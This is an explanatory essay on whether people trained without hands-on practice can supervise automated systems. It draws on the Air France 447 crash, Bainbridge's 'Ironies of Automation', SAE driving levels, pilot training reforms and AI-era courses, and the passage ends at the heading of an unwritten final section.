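# Can trainees who never do the work by hand supervise automated systems?

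## The question: who takes over when nobody has done the work by hand?

When a task is automated, a person usually stays on as a supervisor, who monitors the system and has to step in when it fails. Pilots monitor autopilots, drivers monitor cars that steer themselves, and some teachers now check marks that a program has given. Stepping in is called a takeover, and it often comes with little warning. Most of today's supervisors learned the work through practice by hand, which means doing the task without the automation, even if it is mental work such as navigating or planning a lesson. Their successors may not learn it that way, and engineers and psychologists have worried since at least the early 1980s about whether they can do the job.

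### Flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed soon after by the automatic thrust control. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

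The copilot who was flying said that he had the controls, and pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other copilot called out that they had lost the speed readings. The aeroplane climbed some 3,000 feet, losing speed. Forty-six seconds after the disconnection, the stall warning began to sound (in a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle to hold the aeroplane up). It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The flying pilot kept trying to raise the nose when only a descent could have helped. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection and did not recognise the stall either. The aeroplane hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

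In a takeover like this one, the crew has to detect that something is wrong, diagnose the problem, and recover, which means bringing the aeroplane back to a safe state and keeping it there.

An alarm alerted the pilots to a problem, and both noticed within seconds that the speed readings were bad. They were slow to notice, or missed altogether, the effects of their own response, first the climb and then the approaching stall. They did worse at diagnosing the fault. Air France had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but neither copilot called for it. The cockpit display listed consequences of the fault, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but no message named the cause. BEA thinks the flying pilot may have believed the plane was going too fast, since he reduced thrust and later tried to extend the speedbrakes.

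Recovery required very little at first. When BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds without the pilot's inputs, the aeroplane rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude barely changed.

The three jobs do not follow a fixed order, and failing at one can cause failure at the others. Airlines and manufacturers teach crews to steady the aircraft before they look for the cause, and BEA concluded that the crew's initial failure to control the flight path also made it impossible for them to understand the situation. In thirteen earlier losses of airspeed readings on the same family of aircraft, BEA found no sign that any crew had applied the procedure, and four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. All thirteen aeroplanes still stayed within their safe limits, because the pilots gave priority to flying and either held a cruise attitude or descended on purpose.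 Flying well enough can make up for a poor diagnosis, at least when the fault clears by itself in a few minutes.

The pilots' skill explains only part of the accident. The stall warning cut out whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so lowering the nose, which was the right response, could set it off again. The cross-bars that show a pilot where to point the nose vanished and reappeared several times, and they sometimes indicated a climb. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), and both companies said they would appeal. The court counted inadequate pilot training among the known risks that should have received attention sooner, according to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*.

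### Control skills and cognitive skills

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the supervisor's position in terms that are still useful, though she wrote mainly about operators of industrial plants. Automation leaves the operator to monitor the system and, if something goes wrong, to call someone more experienced or take over. Steadying the process after a takeover requires control skills, the hand-eye part of the task, such as steering a car or holding an altitude. Finding the fault requires cognitive skills, such as tracking one's position, planning the next step and recognising what a set of symptoms means.

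Detection and diagnosis draw mostly on cognitive skills. Recovery draws on both cognitive and manual skills, since a pilot has to choose the right manoeuvre as well as fly it. The same person can do well with one kind of skill and badly with the other, as did the crews who flew safely through a fault they had misread.

Both depend on what psychologists call an internal model, a learned sense of how a system responds. Someone with a good one predicts what the machine will do next and notices when it does something else, but a bad one misleads. The BEA suggests that the flying pilot on Flight 447 may have expected to recover with full thrust and a nose-up attitude of about twelve degrees, which is close to what crews learn for a stall warning at take-off. That could not work in the thin air near the aeroplane's ceiling. Researchers would call this a problem of transfer, the effect of training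 in one task or setting on performance in another. Much of the disagreement about future supervisors is over how much doing a job teaches people about watching it, and how much watching it teaches them about doing it.

### Skills that fade and skills that never form

Supervisors can lack a skill for two reasons. Skill decay is the loss of a learned skill through disuse. A never-acquired skill is one the person did not learn because automation did the task throughout training.

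Medical writers have their own terms for this problem, prompted by AI tools that read scans and suggest diagnoses. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses "deskilling" for the erosion of a clinician's existing capability and "never-skilling" for the failure to develop one, and credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the terms together. They also described the risk of "mis-skilling", in which someone learns a machine's errors as good practice. According to *AI In Dental Education*, never-skilling occurs in the formative years and deskilling among experienced clinicians.

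That division by career stage is a little too simple. Expertise is uneven, and a doctor with decades of experience can still meet a condition for which she has no mental template. The pilots of Flight 447 had flown 10,988, 6,547 and 2,936 hours, and the least experienced, who was at the controls, also held a glider licence. But neither copilot had trained in flight to handle an aeroplane by hand at high altitude, where crews rarely do so, and they had practised stalls only at low altitude, in simulator sessions where they knew the warning was coming. BEA criticized current training for limiting pilots' ability to "acquire or maintain" basic skills, and both problems applied to this crew.

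Whether someone lost a skill or never learned it affects both the remedy and how to measure the gap. A refresher course is meant for people who once had the skill. Researchers can detect decay by testing the same person twice, but someone who never had the skill has no earlier score, so the only way to see the gap is to compare that person with someone who learned by hand.

### What the levels of driving automation ask of people

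Road vehicles have the most explicit division of labour between person and machine. SAE International, an engineers' association that writes vehicle standards, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere, in all conditions). *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a one-page chart, organises the levels by what the person in the driver's seat has to do. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here, and the table sets them against the three jobs.

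| Level | What the car does | Who detects | Who diagnoses | Who recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers, brakes and accelerates | The driver, constantly | The driver | The driver |
| 3 | Does all the driving in limited conditions | Mostly the system, which asks the driver to take over | The driver, who must read the traffic after the request | The driver |
| 4 | Does all the driving in limited conditions | The system | The system | The system |

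At SAE Level 2 the person is still driving, legally and practically, even with both feet off the pedals. According to *Levels of Automation*, from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an American industry association, the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning". An airliner's crew in cruise is in a roughly similar position, though the SAE levels cover only road vehicles.

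At Level 3 the driver may stop watching the road but must stay available to take over, a role the standard calls the "fallback-ready user". The system usually detects when the driver is needed and requests a takeover, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns in *Level 3 Automated Driving* that a mechanical failure, for instance, may come with no request. If the driver doesn't respond to a request, the car may respond crudely, for example by stopping in its lane.

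At Level 4 the system handles its own failures and brings the car to a state of minimal risk, typically a stop. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, describes the human's role as "you ride" in its *Levels of Automation*.

These levels describe duties, not ability. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the full text behind the chart, defines each level by the role the designers expect a person to play, whether or not the person plays it. A driver who ignores the road at Level 1 still has the role of driver. By the same logic, somebody who had hardly ever steered a car would have the same duties at Level 2 as somebody with thirty years of driving experience.

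A higher level of automation does not always mean less practice, either. With a Level 3 feature for traffic jams or a Level 4 feature that only parks the car, the driver still does the rest of the trip by hand. A Level 4 taxi gives its passengers no practice, but it never needs them to take over. The problem arises when a system does nearly all the driving but still needs a driver.

### Why the problem arrives late

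Suppose a company has 300 supervisors with 30-year careers and evenly spread ages, so ten retire and ten join each year. All 300 have practiced the work by hand, but that practice ends today, so nobody who joins later will have it.

After ten years, 100 of the original supervisors have retired and 200 remain, so two thirds of the workforce still have hand training. After 20 years one third do, and after 30 years nobody does. Bainbridge had already reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of their former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

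The early years look reassuring because most supervisors still have hand training. In an invented example, hand-trained supervisors botch one takeover in 100 and the others botch two. After five years, only a sixth of supervisors lack hand training, and the overall rate has risen from 1 to about 1.17 in 100. A company with a few dozen takeovers a year could not tell that increase from chance. The rate reaches 1.33 after ten years and doubles to 2 only after thirty.

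Working in pairs hides the loss of hand-trained workers for longer. If a company always pairs someone from the older half of its workforce with someone from the younger half, as airlines tend to do with captains and copilots, every pair will include a hand-trained person for the first 15 years after the company drops hand practice. The employer therefore saves money at once, while any harm falls on somebody else much later.

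Skills also decay. After 20 years, the remaining hand-trained third will have gone that long without doing the work by hand, unless they have been kept in practice. A drop in performance at that point would reflect both decayed skills and skills never learned, and accident statistics alone would not separate the two.

In real workforces, automation usually arrives in stages, which slows the change, while workforce growth or mid-career departures would speed it up. The basic pattern still holds, and the delay lasts decades.

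### Why there is so little direct evidence

The same arithmetic explains why most studies of supervisors test people who first learned the work by hand. Until a transition is well advanced, there is hardly anyone else to test. By the time there are plenty of supervisors without hand training, the hand-trained supervisors needed for comparison are retiring.

Existing research focuses more on skills that decay than on skills that were never learned. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers from *Human Factors* in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*. Their scheme includes skill decay as one of the main long-term effects on people, but has no separate category for a skill that was never learned. They also observe that the field has mostly studied perception and movement tasks, often in emergencies, so its findings may not apply to office work or to marking essays.

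In medicine, there is more concern about this problem than evidence for it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers (who carry out ultrasound scans), warns that trainees who learn only with AI may never become able to tell when it is wrong. The review also says there is no direct evidence even that sonographers lose skills they already have. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists in ten countries, found substantial concern about losing procedural skill, but it did not measure performance. Most respondents worked in places that had barely begun to use AI.

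So researchers have to study the question indirectly, through laboratory tasks that are new to everyone, beginners in simulators, and the few occupations where automation came early. People who have tried to answer it fall into three camps. Some hold that supervisors must first learn the work by hand, because doing it teaches them to notice, understand and fix faults. Others hold that supervision is a separate skill, and that training on faults and takeovers can teach it without years of routine manual work. A third group would remove the need for human takeover by building systems that get themselves to safety when something fails.

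## The case that supervisors must first learn the work by hand

The argument for hand training goes back to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch (2017) counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited it by November 2016. Bainbridge defines an irony as a combination of circumstances that leads to the opposite of what one might expect. Her chief example is a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible, but still relies on them for "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate".

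### The steps of Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge begins with control skills. Experienced operators move an industrial process to a new level smoothly, with very few adjustments, while inexperienced operators make the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the sense of how far to move a control and when, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. Clumsy control also makes diagnosis harder, because when the plant responds oddly, the operator can't easily tell whether it has a fault or he has misjudged his correction.

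Strauch, who had retired from the American agency that investigates transport accidents, finds this pattern in a cruise ship accident. The second mate thought the automatic navigation system was turning the ship too sharply, so he switched it off and steered by hand. His corrections made the turns worse until the ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. But the mate didn't know that his superiors had entered the wrong sea state and raised the steering limit, so lack of practice was at most part of the cause.

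Finding a fault takes knowledge of the process, and an operator who meets an unfamiliar fault needs enough of it to invent a new strategy. Bainbridge says that people retrieve such knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, which is a point about skill decay. She also says that it develops "only through use and feedback about its effectiveness", so trainees taught it in a classroom without practical exercises won't understand or remember much of it. This claim matters most for people who have never done the work, but Bainbridge cites no study for it.

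Operators also need a current mental picture of the process, including the predictions and decisions they have already made about it. This picture takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over at once has only minimal information. Hand training from long ago does little to help, since a veteran who hasn't been following the process lacks the picture too.

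Finally, automation removes the easy parts of the job, which used to provide practice, and leaves people with the hardest cases. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. Calling in a supervisor doesn't help if the supervisor is also out of practice. Strauch gives the example of an oil pipeline that burst in Michigan in 2010. Controllers in Edmonton misread the alarms for more than 17 hours and restarted the pumps twice, and the supervisors they consulted agreed with their wrong diagnosis. More than 800,000 gallons of oil spilled.

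Bainbridge says that later generations of operators will lack the manual skills that automated systems "are riding on". She reports this as "some concern", but she offers no data and doesn't say who was concerned. There can't have been much to measure in 1983, since by her account former manual operators were still doing the monitoring. Her remark is a prediction from her claim about use and feedback, so it depends on that claim being right.

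### Hand control, simulators and unknown faults

Bainbridge first suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If this is "laughable", she writes, employers must provide simulators. Operators can learn the basic behaviour of a process on a very primitive simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Simple pictures of a control panel are enough for learning to diagnose faults that show up in a steady reading, but faults that show up as changes over time require a simulator with changing readings.

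Simulators can't prepare trainees for every fault because, she writes, "unknown faults cannot be simulated." Engineers may also not know how the plant would behave during a fault that they can predict but nobody has experienced. She therefore wants training to concentrate on general strategies, for instance by giving trainees rare events that the instructor knows about and they don't. Written procedures can't cover every possibility either, and she finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

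Nuclear regulators have adopted similar remedies. Under the American rules described in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter to keep an active licence. Operators also practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary. By contrast, Strauch notes that the airline whose Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco in 2013 had discouraged even occasional manual flying.

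The limit on simulators also applies to hand practice, since someone who runs a plant by hand for ten years will not meet a fault that has never happened. But everyday work may expose people to many small oddities that no instructor planned, and these could teach them to cope with surprise. Simulator sessions, by contrast, can become predictable. According to Strauch, the pipeline controllers' simulator training had become routine and left them unprepared for the rupture.

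### Reason's version, and the second generation

The psychologist James Reason took up the argument in *Human Error* (1990), which Macroresilience's *People Make Poor Monitors For Computers* (2011) quotes at length. He agreed that operators lose the skills that employers keep them for. He added that employers keep operators to reason through problems no designer foresaw, but people under the stress of an emergency tend to fall back on stored routines drawn from their own past experience. A supervisor's past experience consists mostly of monitoring the plant and occasionally adjusting it while it runs normally.

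Reason's account makes the lack of hand practice look worse, because a supervisor without it has no suitable routine to fall back on. It also means that the wrong hand practice can do harm. If the pilot flying Flight 447 was applying a take-off routine, he had practised by hand, but in conditions too different from the emergency.

Macroresilience's 2013 blog post *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation* gives the fullest early statement of the generational argument. It predicts problems with a second generation of drivers, teachers and soldiers who never did the routine work, and notes that first-generation experts are often the keenest to automate parts of their own job. It also argues that the shift to automation is almost impossible to reverse. Going back to the old manual tools would make things worse at first, because the new supervisors have never used them, so after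 each failure more automation looks like the best option. The mechanism is plausible, but the post offers no measurements of second-generation supervisors.

Others have extended Bainbridge's reasoning. *The ironies of automation… still going strong at 30?* (2012) concludes that the more people depend on technology, the more they need well-practised staff as a last line of defence. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that training, procedures and design can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve, as Bainbridge said of automation. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has made a related argument about moral skill.

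### The argument applied to AI

Most of the recent restatements concern AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task on their own while a person approves or reviews the work. Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, calls Bainbridge's remark about later generations the "next-generation dilemma". He argues that the successors of today's checkers will have neither the knowledge to do the job nor the opportunity to acquire it. One solution he considers is a new job, "AI fixer", for people who keep doing by hand what AI usually does and step in when it fails.

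Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, "Oversight degrades the overseer." They warn that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the foundational skills to become experts at it, and they recommend that overseers regularly do the task without AI. They reject the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is running. They also cite workers' own reports of declining attention and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI. This is some evidence that AI use affects overseers, but none of it compares overseers who learned by hand with those who didn't.

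*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) makes the same point about junior staff. When AI generates the ideas and drafts the communications, they lose the work that builds judgment. It predicts that this gap in judgment will go unnoticed until a new kind of problem arrives. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that better AI can weaken oversight, because reviewers have less first-hand command of the work.

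Gan and Gan turn that last idea into a mathematical model. Their example is an organisation that uses an automated checker alongside human reviewers and bears the full cost of errors. With a better checker, the organisation catches 99.3 percent of errors instead of 86.8 percent, but it stops routine practice because human skill adds little while the checker works. If the better checker fails, the reviewers at first catch only 21.5 percent of errors, whereas they would catch 75 percent if the worse checker failed. These figures come from assumptions, not observations. Still, the model shows that an organisation can neglect practice without being careless, because its managers foresee the loss of skill and accept it.

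### Does the argument require hand practice?

Bainbridge's premises support a narrower conclusion than some of her successors draw. If knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback, people who merely watch will not acquire it. But trainees could get both without doing the routine work that the machine now does, for example by diagnosing a simulated fault, trying a remedy and seeing the result. Bainbridge thought simulators could teach a good deal. She also observed that operators who face frequent alarms get plenty of experience in controlling and thinking about the process.

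Supervising many machines at once might also provide practice. Steve Waldman, a reader of the Macroresilience post, asked whether one pilot supervising fifty drones might have to step in often enough to stay skilled. The blogger replied that it would depend on the field. Nobody can closely watch fifty drones, but a pilot who only answers their distress signals might get enough experience if there were enough signals.

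Gan and Gan say that organisations need not preserve every task through which people once learned. They point to medical education, where simulation with deliberate practice has outperformed traditional clinical training for specific skills. They say organisations should assess task by task whether exercises can reproduce the range of cases in routine work. The argument for hand practice is therefore strongest where the unplanned variety of real work matters and nobody knows how to imitate it.

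Another objection is that the trouble comes from missing feedback, not from automation itself. Norman (1989) argues this in *The "Problem" of Automation* by comparing two imagined captains, one who hands control to an autopilot and one who hands it to a first officer. Neither captain is flying by hand. If a fuel leak slowly unbalances the aeroplane, the autopilot compensates silently, while the first officer would probably remark that he keeps having to correct more and more. Norman admits that designers did not yet know how to provide such feedback well.

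Norman also describes a 1979 commuter flight, with no automation involved, on which the first officer failed to notice that the captain was incapacitated. United Airlines had staged similar situations in a simulator, and a quarter of the aeroplanes hit the ground. So people can lose track of the situation whenever somebody else has control. This is a good reply to the part of Bainbridge's argument about the running picture, but a weaker one for people who never learned the job, because both of Norman's imaginary captains already know how to fly. Better feedback might help beginners learn by watching, and Kessel and Wickens tested a version of that idea in the laboratory.

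Strauch reports that the United States commonly had two or three major air transport accidents a year around 1983, and far fewer by 2017, even as automation spread. That is strong evidence against the view that automation has made flying more dangerous overall. But commercial pilots typically still learned on simple aircraft without automation, so the record is little help in judging pilots who never flew by hand. Casner's study of how pilots' skills fade has the same limitation.

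To refute the claim that hand practice is necessary, researchers would need to find supervisors who never did the work by hand but handle failures as well as those who did. Both groups should have the same displays, the same time to assess the situation, and faults that are new to them. Researchers should score detection, diagnosis and recovery separately, because supervisors without hand practice might notice faults as well as the hand-trained group and still be unable to fix them. They should also test both groups again after a few years, in case skills learned by hand last longer. If people who had only watched and read did equally well, that would also refute Bainbridge's broader claim about use and feedback.

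Counting only the faults people catch would be misleading, since someone who rejects everything catches them all. Gan and Gan recommend d′, a standard index that rises with the share of faults a person catches and falls with the share of sound cases they wrongly flag. The study would also have to be fairly large. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, so a difference of less than about 0.7 between two people who each took it could easily be chance. If both wrongly flagged 5 percent of the sound cases, a difference of 0.7 would be roughly the difference between catching half the faults and catching a quarter of them.

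## The case that supervision can be taught directly

Someone can accept Bainbridge's claim about use and feedback and still doubt that trainees need to practise the old manual work. On this view, supervising is a different job from doing the work and has its own skills, so trainees should practise watching an automated system, noticing when it goes wrong, working out why and putting it right.

### Monitoring as a job of its own

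Airlines already separate monitoring from flying. At any moment one pilot is the "pilot flying" and the other is the "pilot monitoring", whose main task is to watch the flight path and how the first pilot manages it. IATA's *Flight Path Management Recommendations* (2026), guidance from the airlines' trade association, defines monitoring as comparing an actual state with an expected one. The monitoring pilot needs to know what should happen next, notice when it doesn't, and speak up or take over, but needs skill at steering only to take over.

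IATA estimates that airline pilots have automation engaged 90 to 95 percent of the time. In the 35 fatal accidents it examined from 2020 to 2025, weaknesses in communication, teamwork, decision-making and situational awareness were more common than weaknesses in controlling the aeroplane, whether by hand or through the automation. These findings are a good reason to spend more training time on supervision, but they don't justify dropping hand flying. Airline pilots learn to fly by hand, so the figures show only where people with that training still fall short. IATA also urges airlines to promote manual flying.

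Some programming teachers now describe their subject in similar terms. According to *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a student who lets an AI agent change a program should be able to explain the intended change, justify the agent's permissions, inspect the altered lines, interpret the tests, identify side effects and describe a recovery plan. These skills cover detection, diagnosis and recovery, and a student could practise all of them on code someone else wrote. But the paper treats them as ordinary software engineering in a new form, and as a reason to teach the fundamentals more deliberately.

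### Rehearsing what hardly ever happens

On most days of routine hand work nothing goes wrong, so it gives little practice in emergencies. The *Manual of Evidence-based Training* (2013), from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes a method for choosing what pilots should rehearse instead. Experienced pilots rated each threat from one to five on how often a pilot would have to intervene (one meant once in a career or less), how bad the likely outcome would be without training for it, and how much training would help.

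ICAO multiplied each threat's ratings for likelihood, severity and training benefit. A threat that is rare (1), catastrophic (5) and critical to train for (5) scores 25, while one that occurs yearly (4), has minor consequences (2) and benefits little from training (2) scores 16. ICAO also kept any threat with a high training benefit, however rare.

Suppose pilots meet a certain failure on average once in a thirty-year career. Roughly seven in ten pilots with ten years' experience would never have handled it. An instructor with a simulator can stage it several times in a morning. In *Pilot Project* (Baldwin, 2013), Peter Wolfe, who ran an American body for certifying professional pilots, said that simulators also expose trainees to malfunctions too dangerous to try in an aeroplane.

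This argument is strong for recovering from known emergencies but less persuasive for noticing them, which depends on knowing what normal running looks like. A simulator session packed with failures gives trainees little practice at recognizing normal running.

### The ICAO panel and the light aircraft

The fullest official version of the argument came from a panel that ICAO set up to review pilot licensing. *The Multi Crew Pilot Licence*, by Wikander and Dahlström, traces the panel's history. An earlier panel tried to change the rules between 1982 and 1986 but did not win enough support. In October 2000 ICAO called an industry meeting in Madrid. An ICAO official later told the Flight Safety Foundation that the meeting had concluded that qualifying pilots by hours of experience hindered good training for beginners. The new panel worked from 2002 to 2005, with 64 participants from eighteen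 states and five international organisations. In its early analysis, the panel concluded that automation had shifted the skills an airline pilot needs from mainly manual towards cognitive.

Under the traditional system, beginners built up hours in small propeller aeroplanes, often alone. In a working paper, the panel argued that much of this time was wasted or worse. A swept-wing jet has a far wider range of speeds, and pilots take off, land and combine pitch with power differently, so the panel thought they could learn to handle a jet only in a jet or in the best class of simulator. It also reasoned that people under great stress revert to the basics they learned first. A pilot thoroughly drilled in a light aircraft might then do the wrong thing in an airliner, so the panel considered such training, beyond a certain level, "counterproductive, if not unsafe".

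Reason's account of stress fits this argument. So does the possible take-off habit on Flight 447, although that habit would have come from airliner training. But the working paper names no accident or study to support its claim that "the facts show" the danger of light-aircraft habits.

Some participants thought that basic flying skills would suffer badly. The panel replied that teamwork, communication and structured decisions matter more when a crew faces an abnormal situation. It still wanted students to fly light aircraft enough to feel real aerodynamic forces, learn radio language, trust the sensations of moving in three dimensions, and develop responsibility and self-confidence.

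The outcome was the multi-crew pilot licence, which ICAO introduced in 2006 and which trains beginners as co-pilots largely in simulators. It is not a precedent for supervisors with no hand skills, because the panel said there was "no question" that airline pilots must be able to control a modern airliner by hand in all situations. The panel wanted trainees to practise hand flying in a simulated airliner instead of a different kind of aircraft. The dispute was about how well skills transfer from one machine to another, and both sides assumed that pilots had to learn to fly by hand.

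CAE, which makes simulators and trains pilots, told FlightGlobal that a traditional course aims to give students the minimum skill, knowledge and exposure time that the licence prescribes, while a multi-crew course aims at the skills, knowledge and attitudes needed to do the job. CAE sells both the simulators and the courses, so it has an interest in the contrast. But the contrast is fair, because somebody can log the required hours without becoming good at the work.

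Training for the job depends on how the designers describe the job, though. If they based the description on how a co-pilot spends the day, it would hardly include takeovers. Ratings such as ICAO's, which count severity as well as frequency, are one way to avoid this.

FlightGlobal adds that every pilot whose mistakes had led to disaster in the previous twenty years had trained under the old system. But nearly every other airline pilot had too, so there were few pilots trained differently to compare them with.

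### A course with planted errors

A teaching design for physics students goes further than the ICAO panel, because it asks most of them to give up most of the hand work. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (Engelhardt, 2026) describes courses in which students simulate physical systems on a computer. AI agents can now write and run those simulations. Engelhardt wants students to be able to do the physics themselves, but to know computing only well enough to direct the work, discuss it and judge whether the result is plausible.

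Students begin the course by writing an Euler integrator by hand. This program of about fifteen lines predicts motion by using force to update velocity and position in small time steps. Students watch it fail when the steps are too long, then have to write it in a quiz without AI. They use a ready-made routine only after that, and an agent later. The general rule is that students learn how a method works before they use it as a black box. They don't have to build every method, though. Engelhardt points out that nobody makes physics students write their own fast Fourier transform, a standard routine for splitting a signal into frequencies.

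When students do delegate, they specify the problem, roughly predict the answer, hand the work to the agent, check the result, and interpret it, in that order. They have to predict before delegating so that they have an expected result to compare the plot with, which applies IATA's definition of monitoring to homework.

Engelhardt then gives students a simulation with a subtle planted error and grades their diagnosis. The force may have the wrong sign, the time step may be ten times too long, or the program may use the wrong potential (the formula from which it derives the forces). He has set such quizzes for years, but says real sessions with AI agents are now the richest source of errors.

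Students can check a simulation of a mass bouncing on a frictionless spring by seeing whether its energy stays constant. The simplest Euler method adds a little energy at every step. With about 63 steps per bounce, the energy grows by 1 percent a step and nearly doubles over one bounce. With ten times as many steps, it grows by only about 6 percent per bounce. The check therefore catches a time step that is too long, but it can miss a wrong potential, because a simulation of the wrong spring can also conserve energy. To find that error, the student has to compare the result with a case whose answer is already known. Engelhardt teaches nine such checks, including units, rough size and limiting cases, and admits that they reduce the room for undetected errors without eliminating it.

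Finally, each student defends AI-assisted work in a ten-minute conversation. Engelhardt removes the explanatory comments from the code so the student can't read them aloud, then asks questions such as which plots would change if the mass doubled. A student who can't show that the result is credible fails, whatever the total score.

Students in these exercises know that the simulation is broken, so they practise diagnosing faults but not detecting them. A supervisor doesn't know which results are bad, and most are fine. Mixing sound simulations in with the faulty ones would let students practise detection too, and would show how often they raise false alarms.

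IATA's course for airline pilots comes closer to the real task. An instructor sits in one of the pilots' seats and makes mistakes on purpose, such as skipping a required call, choosing a descent mode that lets the speed build up, or not asking for the landing gear to come up. The mistakes must be realistic and not extreme, and the trainee must notice them, intervene and return the flight to normal. These trainees already hold a licence for the aircraft, so the course provides little evidence about beginners.

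#### How much hand work is enough?

Engelhardt says he does not know whether a brief spell of building things by hand is enough, and calls this the framework's "central untested assumption". He himself raises the objection that pilots' manual skills faded even though their training was far longer than one encounter with an integrator. He replies that weekly quizzes keep the skill in use, and he calls the design a bet. He also asks whether students will learn to check or merely go through the motions of checking.

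The design has little experience behind it. Engelhardt has run the AI-free quizzes for three autumns, with about fifteen students each time, and the defences for one semester, in classes of three and five. The full version first ran in autumn 2026.

He also reports that, after a week-long workshop in June 2026, he used an agent to build a working dashboard for his university's teaching software without writing the code. He says he could do this because he already understood the concepts, and adds that anyone can see whether a dashboard works, which isn't true of a physics simulation. His success is therefore evidence about a supervisor trained by hand, like most of the evidence on this subject.

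*Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) makes the stronger claim that students who have built AI systems by hand have the judgment to supervise the tools, and that students who have only prompted them do not. But its course never got to the part where students would build a small language model, because a team project used up the time. Neither course has yet included a comparison of students who built things with students who didn't.

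### Navigators, flight engineers and calculators

Other occupations have dropped a lower-level skill without obvious disaster. Large airliners once carried a navigator, a flight engineer and a radio operator as well as the pilots. Better equipment replaced all three, leaving two pilots to supervise systems that do work most pilots have never done by hand. Few pilots today could find their position over an ocean with a sextant. Flying became much safer over the same decades, though for many reasons.

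Pilots who oversee automated navigation are a real example of people supervising work they never learned, in a setting where mistakes can kill. But the crew lost only some of its skills when the navigator left, and the remaining pilots could still fly. Pilots also still study the theory. Wikander and Dahlström list general navigation and radio navigation among the examination subjects for the multi-crew licence. And a crew whose navigation equipment fails usually has time to switch to a second system or ask a controller for help. Engineers largely removed the need to take over the navigator's work by hand, so pilots didn't have to be trained to do it at short notice.

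Engelhardt relies on the precedent of school calculators. A slide rule gives the digits of an answer but not the position of the decimal point, so its users had to estimate the size of the result in their heads. Calculators removed that need, and teachers feared that pupils would lose the habit. Engelhardt cites two meta-analyses, by Hembree and Dessart (1986) and Ellington (2003). As he summarises them, calculators do no harm and often help, provided that teachers deliberately maintain pupils' number sense.

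Because of that proviso, the example supports giving people the tool along with some deliberate practice of the underlying skill, which is roughly Engelhardt's course, but not leaving the skill out. A calculator is also easier to supervise, because it is almost never wrong if the user presses the right keys, and the user never has to take over a half-finished sum with only seconds left. Engelhardt makes a related point that physicists can trust standard software routines without reading the code because millions of users would have found a serious error by now, whereas a simulation that an agent has just written has had only one user.

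### Failures that nobody foresaw

The main objection is that Bainbridge's point about unknown faults also applies to planted errors, because an instructor can plant only errors that somebody has thought of.

ICAO accepts the premise. Its manual says that nobody can foresee every plausible accident, and that the next one may be completely unexpected. It faults older training for ignoring this. After each new kind of accident, regulators added it to the list of events pilots had to repeat, until the list filled the available time and training became box-ticking. ICAO's alternative is to train a limited number of general competencies, such as solving problems, communicating and managing workload, and to use scenarios only as a way to develop them. A pilot who has mastered these competencies "should" be able to manage a situation they were not trained for.

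This is the best reply available, and it is reasonable. A crew that has learned to steady the aeroplane, share out the work and question its first explanation has skills it can use with any fault.

The difficulty is that everything rests on the word "should". ICAO drew on observers' reports from about 10,000 flights, recorded data from more than 3 million, and over 3,000 accidents and incidents. That is an excellent basis for choosing scenarios, but it doesn't measure whether competence gained in them carries over to faults of a different kind. The manual also covers the recurrent training of pilots who are already qualified, and manual control is itself one of the nine competencies in IATA's current list. (A newer edition replaced the manual in April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for Intertek Inform's *Manual of Evidence-Based Training*.)

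IATA's course shows how hard it is to teach supervision directly. The behaviours it lists for pilots include adapting to situations where no guidance or procedure exists, but its designers state that the course never puts trainees in such a situation.

Engelhardt's use of real agent sessions suggests a partial solution, since the agents make errors that a teacher might never have invented. But the teacher can collect only the errors that somebody caught, so the exercise will leave out any that fooled everyone who looked at them.

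## The case for removing the human takeover

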